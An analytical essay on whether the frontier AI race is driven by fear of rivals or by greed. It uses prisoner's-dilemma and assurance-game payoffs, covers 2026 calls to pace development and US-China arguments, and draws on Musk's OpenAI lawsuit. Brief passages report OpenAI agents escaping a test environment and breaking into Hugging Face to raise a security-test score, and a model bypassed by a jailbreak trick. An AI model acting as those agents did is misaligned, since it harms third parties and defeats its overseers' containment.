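# The AI race: self-protection or greed?

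## What the race is, and what "necessity" and "greed" would mean

The AI race is the competition among a small group of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, to build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence. Companies that train models at this level are called frontier AI companies. The main American competitors are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Chinese competitors include DeepSeek and Alibaba. The American and Chinese governments also have a stake in the outcome, although people disagree about how far the Chinese government is competing in the race that American leaders describe.

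The companies want to build a product that could do most paid work. OpenAI's goal is artificial general intelligence, which means AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable tasks, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Investors already price in much of that hope. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Governments want power, or at least to keep it from a rival. Everyone is also watching for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, because a small lead might then widen fast.

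Many of the people running this race say its pace is dangerous. They claim necessity, saying they cannot slow down alone because less careful rivals would overtake them. Their critics answer that the companies go fast to become rich and powerful, and that the rivals are an excuse. Both explanations fit the same behaviour, so watching who trains the next model first won't show which is right. That would require knowing how each competitor would act if its rivals held back.

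### The calls to slow down

The argument went public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* lists the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the supporters, along with Musk. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, did not sign. Two months later all three signed a one-sentence statement, which Time printed in full, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not commit anyone to slowing down. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until the public wanted it and scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. The AI Safety Newsletter reported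 more than 50,000 signatories.

In 2026 the AI companies themselves began asking for a way to slow development. On 4 June Anthropic was the first to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). The following week OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development when needed (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get a better score on a security test.

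A week after that disclosure, employees of the frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They described every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The first count was 1,224 signatures. A week later, congressman Josh Gottheimer put the number at more than 1,300 in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). The signatories were a small share of the workforce, roughly 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, according to a tally based on LinkedIn headcounts that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab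 Employee Open Letter*. But they included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text as companies.

On 12 September the request changed from preparing to slow down to slowing down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for the change: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a more capable swarm of agents with the same disposition as the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thought the 2023 pause had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, Altman agreed by lunchtime that "we need to pace the frontier",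 and Hassabis called the direction correct that evening. Berkowitz remarked that it was not yet clear whether the four meant the same thing by "slow".

The Trump administration refused to slow AI development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already given the reason on 8 September: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." On 13 September President Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". He attributed the warnings to unnamed "negative forces" talking about "things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang (2026), *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted some guardrails but opposed an emergency moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026)). Garekar (2026), in *Why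 Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought a divided Congress was unlikely to pass significant safety legislation before a major incident. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, thought Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" put him out of step even with Xi Jinping.

Positions have moved a little since. In November, Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing was neither feasible nor desirable, but he now wanted a law with speed limits. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), one of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, is the first to deal with pacing directly, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

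### Greed and fear as payoffs

Most people who explain this situation use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (here, hold back) or defect (race). Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a common view that this is a conflict between individual and group rationality.

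The game has four payoffs. Game theorists write R for the reward when both cooperate, P for the punishment when both defect, T for the temptation payoff of a lone defector, and S for the "sucker's payoff" of a lone cooperator. In a prisoner's dilemma T > R > P > S. That ordering contains two separate reasons to defect:

- The greed term is T − R: what a player gains by racing while the other holds back, compared with both holding back.
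- The fear term is P − S: what a player avoids losing by racing when the other races.

Breaking the game down in this way goes back at least to the psychologist Clyde Coombs. According to *Risk and Prisoner's Dilemma* (Yam, Au and colleagues, 2011), Coombs's *A reparameterization of the prisoner's dilemma game* (1973) recast the game as one person's choice between two gambles. Cooperating yields R or S, and defecting yields T or P, depending on what the other player decides.

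Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation in PD Games*, found that greed and fear were both important for predicting how people behave. They had subjects play four one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with different money payoffs, and divided the greed and fear terms by the spread between the game's highest and lowest payoffs, so that each lies between −1 and 1. Subjects who had earlier succeeded in coordinating with others cooperated more, most of all if they had kept the same partner.

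Studies disagree about whether greed or fear does more harm to cooperation. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* (Kitts, Leal and colleagues, 2016) cites several in which greed mattered more and others in which either was enough. *Redistributive Inequality in Cooperation Dilemmas* (Mantilla, 2012) found that fear lowered cooperation considerably more than greed did. All of these are experiments on individuals, and Kitts and colleagues doubt that such findings carry over to organisations run by boards and management teams, so I would not use them to make guesses about OpenAI or the Chinese state.

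Kitts and colleagues also insist that the two words refer only to differences between payoffs, so a player with a large greed term need not be greedy in the everyday sense.

*The strategy dynamics of collective systems* (Valencia-Romero and Grogan, 2024) classifies the game by the signs of fear and greed. If both are positive, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If only fear is positive, it is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. If neither is positive, holding back is best whatever the other side does.

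### The same game with danger in it

A simple model has two contestants and, at first, no danger. If both go slowly, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, because they spend heavily and neither pulls ahead. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets −1. If racing is dangerous, each racer adds an expected loss of *d* to both sides, because an AI catastrophe would harm more than the company that caused it. Each side's expected loss is then *d* if one races and 2*d* if both do.

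| Payoff to one side | No danger | With danger | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 1.5 | *d* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back (R) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone (T) | 4 | 4 − *d* | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| It holds back alone (S) | −1 | −1 − *d* | −1.5 | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| Both race (P) | 1 | 1 − 2*d* | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Greed term (T − R) | 1 | 1 − *d* | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Fear term (P − S) | 2 | 2 − *d* | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

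When *d* is below 1, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. A side does better by racing even if it knows its rival will hold back, so a promise from the rival doesn't change its choice unless something also punishes cheating. When *d* is between 1 and 2, the greed term is negative, so a side that trusts its rival to hold back wants to do the same and races only if it fears the rival will race. When *d* is above 2, holding back is best even against a rival that races, because joining the race adds more risk than the recovered position is worth.

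In the middle case, a side does better by holding back only if it trusts its rival enough. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the rival holding back. Racing then changes its expected payoff by *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(2 − *d*), which simplifies to 2 − *d* − *p*, so holding back is better once *p* exceeds 2 − *d*. At *d* = 1.2, a side must be more than 80% sure that its rival will hold back; at *d* = 1.8, more than 20% sure. Greater danger and better information about the rival can therefore substitute for each other, within limits.

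The numbers are illustrative, and different ones could change the conclusion. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases soon might score a race by both sides above a slow advance by both, in which case there is no dilemma. The two sides may also disagree about *d*. Trump, who expects the feared events not to happen, is in effect setting it near zero, while Pachocki or Amodei would set it much higher. Much of the disagreement over motives could come from these different values of *d*.

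Commentators use the label "prisoner's dilemma" too freely. Axios applied it to the labs, reasoning that everyone might be safer slowing together while anyone who slows alone risks defeat. But that describes only the fear term, and it is just as true of an assurance game. Martin used the same label for companies unwilling to slow down "without some assurance" about each other. If assurance would be enough for them, they are in an assurance game, which is the easier of the two.

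### States that want safety and states that want more

Scholars of international politics have long argued over a similar distinction. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma, in which a state that arms only to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too, and everyone ends up more heavily armed even though nobody wanted conquest. In 1978 Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. AI seems to meet the second condition, since people can use the same model to find security holes either to repair them or to exploit them.

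Charles Glaser later built a theory around the difference between security-seeking states, which want to keep what they have, and greedy states, which would expand even if they were already safe. States can't be certain of each other's motives, so a security seeker that wants to reassure its rival has to show restraint that a greedy state would not imitate because it would have to give up too much.

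A positive greed term does not always mean that a state is greedy, because the term depends on the nature of the prize as much as on the state's motives. Suppose that the first state to build some very powerful system could dominate all the others permanently. A state that cares only about its own safety might then race even against a rival that has slowed down, because winning would end the threat for good. Its greed term would be positive even though it had no wish to take anything from anyone.

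The reception of Amodei's September essay in China shows how easily the suspicion arises. In the state-run *Global Times* article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) reported Chinese experts' view that the Americans calling for a slowdown and those refusing one both aimed to contain China and preserve American dominance. The reading and the newspaper are both partisan, but the reading has some basis. Amodei had written that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing the United States' lead, and a proposal for restraint that keeps the proposer ahead can look to the other side like another way to win.

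### Three different claims about greed

People who say greed drives the race may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

They may mean that the people in charge, such as Altman, Musk or Amodei, personally want money, fame or control. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, came close to saying this when he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Motives are hard to observe, and unselfish ones can also lead a company to race. Amodei has argued that Anthropic can pull other companies towards safer practice more forcefully if it leads. An executive who believes that has an unselfish reason to want the lead, and so a positive greed term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that players who rationally pursue any goals, selfish or not, can end up in the same trap.

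A second claim is that the pressure to race comes from the market. The people running the firms may be decent enough, but they need enormous sums from investors who expect a return. Martin thought that even if the companies sincerely believed they should slow down, the stock market's reaction would push them hard not to; AI shares fell in the days after the September calls. On this view, replacing the chief executives would change little, and the size of the prize and the way investors pay for it would have to change.

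The third claim is about how companies and politicians use the story of the race. "China will win" is a convenient argument to give a legislator who is drafting a rule. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, complained that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in several states. On the other side, David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council, suspected that the September calls were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies that helped write them. Either charge could be correct even if the danger from rivals is real, because lobbyists can use true claims too.

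### The assurance test

A question closer to the dispute than any of these is whether the actor would slow down if it were assured that its rivals would too. In the game, the answer depends on the sign of the greed term. An actor that would slow down only with that assurance is racing out of fear, and its claim of necessity holds. One that would keep racing anyway wants the lead for its own sake, or for what it could do with it, or doesn't believe in the danger.

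A company can safely say it would slow down if its rivals did, as long as nobody can assure it that they will, so its conduct is the evidence that counts. Sacks proposed one test by daring the companies to slow down at once, without waiting for the government. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) likewise observed that in theory they could do so at any time. But slowing down alone is harder than slowing down together. A company would fail this test in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, so failing it doesn't show which game the company is in. A company's response to a rule that would also bind its rivals is more telling. Such a rule, if someone enforces it, provides the assurance the company says it lacks, so a company that fights it needs to give some other reason, such as a flaw in the rule.

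We also need to specify who the rivals are. An American company might be willing to slow down if its American competitors did, but not if that let Chinese companies catch up. An agreement among American companies would then give them only as much extra time as their lead over Chinese ones.

The test separates refusals in Washington that sounded alike in September. Bessent and Johnson both based their refusals on a prediction about what China would do, so they would lose their stated reason if Beijing made a promise that the United States could check. Trump said that he wanted to stay ahead and that the dangers would not materialize, and such a promise would address neither point.

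## The case that rivals make slowing down alone unviable

When Bessent said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, he gave one step of a longer argument. In full, the argument for states runs like this:

1. The most advanced AI may give the state that controls it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals lastingly.
2. If one state stops, a rival will build that AI anyway.
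3. The rival's victory would be worse than the added risk that comes from building in haste.
4. So a state that stops alone loses safety as well as power.

According to this argument, a state that slows down alone becomes less safe, because someone else still builds the dangerous system and may take less care. If the premises are true, even a person who cared only about preventing a catastrophe, and not about American power, would have to accept that conclusion. Several of the argument's best-known advocates do worry a great deal about catastrophe.

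### What its advocates expect

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, published an influential early version of this argument in June 2024 in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He expected that AI able to do AI research would compress years of progress into months, turning a modest lead into an enormous one. A state a year or two ahead might then have the kind of military superiority that the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. He thought China could still build such AI first, partly by stealing American companies' work. He also thought safety depended on being ahead, because a country with a two-year lead would have time to deal with a dangerous model, unlike one with a two-month lead. He had little faith in a treaty, since a state that broke it might win before the others could respond.

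Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, describes two ways the AI competition could look in that year. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the gap is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing makes up the difference by putting them to use faster. The main American advantage is compute: the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces only 4% as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Yet it says only that American models lead by "at least several months". It attributes the narrow gap to smuggled chips, to data centres outside China that Chinese companies use remotely, and to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies might lock in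 the longer lead if they closed those routes.

Anthropic has two main fears about a Chinese lead. The first is that AI could replace the large numbers of people governments have always needed to carry out surveillance and repression. The second is military. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April, can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

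American officials make the argument more briefly. In June, Bessent said the biggest AI risk facing the country was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he said that if China pulled away "nothing else would matter" and there would be no "day after tomorrow" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*). Johnson opposed a moratorium for the same reason and said the security of "every American family" was at stake.

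Johnson also said that the companies could regulate themselves: "If they want to slow it down, they should" (Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026)). This is hard to reconcile with his objection to a moratorium. If all the leading American companies slowed down, China would gain as much ground as it would under a moratorium of the same length. He may expect only some of them to slow down, or he may think that companies could reverse a voluntary slowdown faster than Congress could repeal a law. But then his objection is to the law, and losing the edge to China matters less to his argument than he suggests.

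### Would second place be final?

The argument depends heavily on the claim that an advantage in AI could be decisive, and its advocates don't quite agree on that claim. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won, whereas it expects a continuing contest for advantage. Yet in the same paper it argues that more compute lets a company run more experiments and find better methods, and that this will produce "a durable lead in AI itself" as models help to build their successors. The case against ever slowing down requires leads to compound in this way, because a state that falls behind for a year may then be unable to recover, while in a continuing contest it could.

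Critics complain that nobody explains how the advantage would work. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* calls the gains from reaching artificial general intelligence first "unspecified". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots and more factories that use AI. A country with a better model still needs minerals, factories and trained engineers to produce drones. Bauschard thinks the lead matters if it creates a specific gap, such as an ability to attack the other side's weapons systems in ways it can't detect, counter or recover from.

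Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, shares some of this concern. In *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, a September 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, he worried that the United States might reach transformative AI with its present defence industry and be unable to take full advantage of it. But he thought that a 60% or 70% chance of such AI arriving within about three years was enough to justify planning for it, and that the United States "shouldn't try to make this a close race".

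That is a fair reply to anyone who demands certainty. The first premise only says that AI *may* give a decisive advantage, and it would be worth a lot to avoid even a modest chance of permanent domination. The best concrete example so far shows an advantage well short of lasting domination, though it could matter a great deal in a war. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with access to Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. A lead of a few months therefore gave the defenders time to repair their software before an attacker had a similar model.

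Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter after a Chinese victory implies that almost any increase in the chance of one would outweigh almost any safety measure, so the government should never delay a model. The administration hasn't acted as if it believed this. In June, Garekar notes, the White House banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards. By October, Bessent was saying that AI companies must take responsibility for the risks they create and that Washington would propose an AI incident warning system with China (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

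### How much sooner, and how much worse

"Someone else will build it" is true of most technologies, and by itself it doesn't tell a government what to do. The government also needs to know how much a slowdown would raise the rival's chance of getting there first (call this *q*) and how much worse the rival's victory would be than its own (*L*). On the other side is what the slowdown buys, which is a reduction *h* in the probability that the state's own AI causes a catastrophe, multiplied by the cost *C* of that catastrophe. Slowing down alone is the better choice if

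*hC* > *qL*.

Suppose a six-month slowdown would reduce the probability of catastrophe by 3 percentage points. The table uses invented values of *q* to show how much depends on the size of the lead.

| Lead before slowing | Rise in the rival's chance of being first (*q*) | Racing is better only if the rival's victory is |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 2 points | more than 1.5 times as bad as the catastrophe |
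| Nine months | 10 points | more than 0.3 times as bad |
| One month | 40 points | more than 0.075 times as bad |

Few people would call a Chinese victory worse than a catastrophe that killed everyone, so on these numbers the case for haste fails if the lead is two years. If the lead is one month, the case holds for anyone who thinks a Chinese victory would be at least a tenth as bad as that catastrophe. People who agree about China and the dangers of AI can therefore still disagree about slowing down because they estimate the lead differently.

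Some of the best reasons to think *q* is small come from people who most want to stay ahead. If Anthropic is right, Chinese companies keep close largely by copying American models and using American chips, and they can't copy a model that no American company has made available. *America First* goes further and suggests that if American companies slowed together, or only delayed making new capabilities public, they might slow everyone and keep their lead. The essay admits that this is speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign laboratory's release depends on the public capabilities of American models. Without a good estimate of that share, neither side can be confident about how far China would get on its own.

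The gap in compute also suggests that catching up is easier than pulling ahead. If American companies stopped advancing, Chinese companies could probably match them within months, because they are already close. To get far ahead, they would need compute that Anthropic says they don't have. People who stress how well export controls have worked can't easily also claim that a short American slowdown would give China a lasting lead. They could reply that the controls can be evaded, and that a rival that has caught up can use its own models to speed up its research. Both are good points, but they count more against a long stop than a short delay.

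The argument also needs evidence that a Chinese victory would be worse, and Anthropic points to safety practices. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Chinese laboratories also often release a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can remove the model's safeguards.

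These figures show a real difference in protection against misuse by outsiders, but they are much weaker evidence about loss of control. In a September essay that Bauschard quotes, Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". But the incident that alarmed him most was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and he wrote in the same essay that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If American companies can't yet control swarms of agents reliably, their finishing first improves safety too little to support the argument.

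Bauschard makes the related objection that Amodei warns AI could escape human control but, when discussing China, assumes the same systems will obey whichever state built them. Amodei answers that China could militarily dominate democracies even if it avoided the alignment risks. That position is consistent, but it rests on a different danger. Who builds AI first matters enormously to someone who mainly fears that a dictatorship will control it, while someone who mainly fears that nobody will control it has less reason to care.

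### A lead can be spent on safety

Early in 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it might spend six months of that lead making sure its own systems were safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, each would have to worry both that the other's AI was unsafe and that the other would use it to dominate, and he saw no good options. Bauschard describes Amodei's September essay as setting a rule that companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects.

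A large lead is therefore as much a reason for caution as for speed. Anthropic's May paper also supports this, warning that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate. A government that accepts this reasoning should decide how much of its lead to give up, and in exchange for what. Trump's answer, that America is ahead and should stay ahead, doesn't address that decision.

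Many safety measures would reduce the lead very little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. It adds that most people who want a full pause want a mutual one. The estimate is rough, but requiring an audit would give up much less of the lead than stopping for a year, so an argument against stopping doesn't automatically apply to audits. Johnson seems to accept this, since he told reporters he favoured independent auditors and transparency.

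Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". So even a critic who wants an immediate pause accepts that a rival could eventually force the United States to resume. He disagrees with Amodei about how much safer AI can be made within the lead, and about whether to pause before negotiating or only afterwards.

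Some people who want the United States to keep a lead over China don't want to use that lead to slow down. Chhabra defended the Biden administration's aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies, arguing that China is preparing for a possible war with the United States. A government that follows this policy strictly can never slow down, since every month of caution makes the lead smaller than it could have been. In 2025, Amodei recognized this conflict between caution and extending the lead. He preferred to widen the gap by holding China back with export controls rather than by accelerating, which leaves less time to be careful.

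Holding China back also carries risks. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips to China and to crack down on smuggling, and Beijing called the whole plan a Cold War script, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the United States secured a lasting advantage. Anthropic instead expects safety talks to go best when the American advantage is large. Beijing's first reaction to the September essay doesn't support that, but Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, think Beijing's position may change once Chinese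 companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

### What a company gives up by slowing down

A company can make a similar argument about other companies, with or without competition from China. Customers tend to choose the best model. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a model's strength had accounted for 80 to 90% of its importance as a competitor. A company that slows down alone can expect to lose revenue, and then the investors who were paying for its next data centre. Researchers who want to work on the most capable systems may leave for a company that has them. The company may also lose influence over the rules. When Johnson announced in September that he and Trump were calling AI executives to the White House, he described the guests as "all the big names that you know".

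If one company drops out of the race, the companies that keep going set the pace. They are also likely to be less careful, because the company that dropped out did so out of caution. Safety-minded people at frontier companies find the argument about less careful rivals most persuasive, and it would apply even if none of them cared about money.

Other companies have stressed the commercial risk or China more. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk. Altman wrote in *The Washington Post* in July 2024 that the future of AI would be either democratic or authoritarian, with no third option. In February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in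 AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that the day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, whom Meta later hired as its chief AI officer, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War".

But competition with China doesn't explain why OpenAI has to keep up with Anthropic. If every American company slowed by the same amount, and by less than the lead they all have over China, they would keep their places relative to one another and stay ahead of China. Amodei made much the same point to ChinaTalk in 2025, saying that Western companies "can all be brought under the same law" while nothing similar governs the United States and China. A company that feels trapped by its American rivals can therefore ask for a law that binds them all, which a state can't do.

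Without such a law, "someone else will build it" is a stronger argument for a company than for a state. Several American companies are close to the frontier, so if one stopped, the others would probably reach the next level of capability nearly as soon. Leicht thinks that even if a single major developer refused to join an industry slowdown, "we still face almost as much risk". But every company can make this argument about the others. Each may be right that stopping alone would change little, but someone else will build it because they all keep going.

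Slowing down also has some commercial benefits. Sacks pointed out that AI companies face enormous product-liability claims if their models enable a truly damaging cyberattack, and he told them to stop pretending that their motive for slowing down was "purely altruistic". He meant this as an accusation, but if he is right, a company that slows down alone gives up some profits but also reduces its risk of such claims.

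### The race to the top

Amodei argues for staying at the frontier because Anthropic can improve other companies by competing with them. In November he explained that by "race to the top" he means showing that responsible practices are possible and then using the market to spread them, not building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. When recruits join because of some safety practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can exert similar pressure, and companies can also adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

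Amodei admits that the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, so a company that slows down loses some of its influence but not all of it. The question is then whether the extra influence that comes with leading is worth the extra speed. The recruiting story can't settle this, because it is Amodei's own account and concerns practices that a rival can adopt while continuing to race. Training the next model six months later would set a rival back far more, and there is less reason to think that losing a few recruits would persuade it to do that.

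Amodei gives three reasons for calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable": authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first is about rivals, and the other two would count against a pause even without competition from China. People who think the technology is too dangerous to build at any speed reject the third. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. That promise is hard to reconcile with the argument about less careful rivals, who would presumably continue after Anthropic stopped.

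Amodei's position in December was more conditional. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would support a pause in frontier development if it included a verifiable freeze in China, and that he warned against the United States delaying alone. A pause would postpone the benefits of AI just as much whether or not China joined, so the authoritarian rival seems to be his deciding reason for opposing a pause by the United States alone.

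## The case that wealth and power drive the race

Amodei's offer to accept a pause that also froze Chinese development requires nothing of him until China agrees. People who think wealth and power drive the race suspect that most of the industry's offers of restraint are similar. They believe that company heads want the wealth and power that winning would bring, that investors have already paid for a share, and that foreign rivals give them a respectable reason to race. The evidence about what the founders wanted was mostly gossip until the spring of 2026, when a lawsuit put some of their private writing in front of a jury.

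### A journal and a $30 billion stake

Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He later sued Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of betraying a charity to enrich themselves. Musk asked for more than $130 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm, not for himself. In *‘He wanted to be CEO’*, Lichtenberg (2026) thought the most damaging exhibit was Brockman's personal journal. In late summer 2017, while the founders argued about whether to set up a for-profit company, Brockman had written, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

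Brockman agreed in court that his stake in OpenAI was now worth close to $30 billion and that he had paid nothing for it. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether Brockman had given back the extra $29 billion. According to Local News Matters, a Californian news site, Brockman struggled to answer directly and finally conceded that he had not. He explained the journal entry by saying that a billion dollars would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile.

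OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), a post from January, had already replied to Musk's use of the journal by printing longer extracts from that November. In them, Brockman and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever prefer a for-profit company but are willing to stay with a non-profit if it can raise enough money. Musk had told them that nobody would give a charity the $10 billion they thought they would need. Brockman also wrote that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". The post doesn't mention the billion-dollar line. In court, Brockman's main defence was that the non-profit's own share of the business is worth as much as $200 billion, making it one of the richest charities in the world. That is a good answer to the charge that he robbed the charity, but it doesn't rule out that he also wanted to be a billionaire.

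Money explains Altman's role in the race less well. He testified that he gave OpenAI $3.75 million when it was a young non-profit, and he has repeatedly said that he holds no direct stake in it, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He does have an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run.

No court has ruled on anyone's motives. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its advisory verdict and dismissed the claims. The jurors did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict form covered only the time limit, and Musk said he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*).

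Brockman's stake in OpenAI seems to me better evidence than his journal. The journal shows that he thought about becoming a billionaire, but he was writing about who would own OpenAI, five years before ChatGPT, and he said nothing there about how fast to build. If a delay took a tenth off OpenAI's value, he would lose about $3 billion. That could affect how he judges whether a delay is needed, even if he is no greedier than anyone else. People find it easy to believe what benefits them financially, and the most convincing case against the founders is that money biases their judgment, not that they are lying. That case also applies to every employee who holds shares, including those who would sincerely say that they came for the mission.

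### Who would be in charge

The trial and the emails released around it contain more about power than about money. OpenAI (2024) recounts in a timeline of the dispute that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive in autumn 2017. Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract saying so. When asked what would happen to his control when he died, Musk supposedly answered that maybe he should pass it to his children. OpenAI also says he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars.

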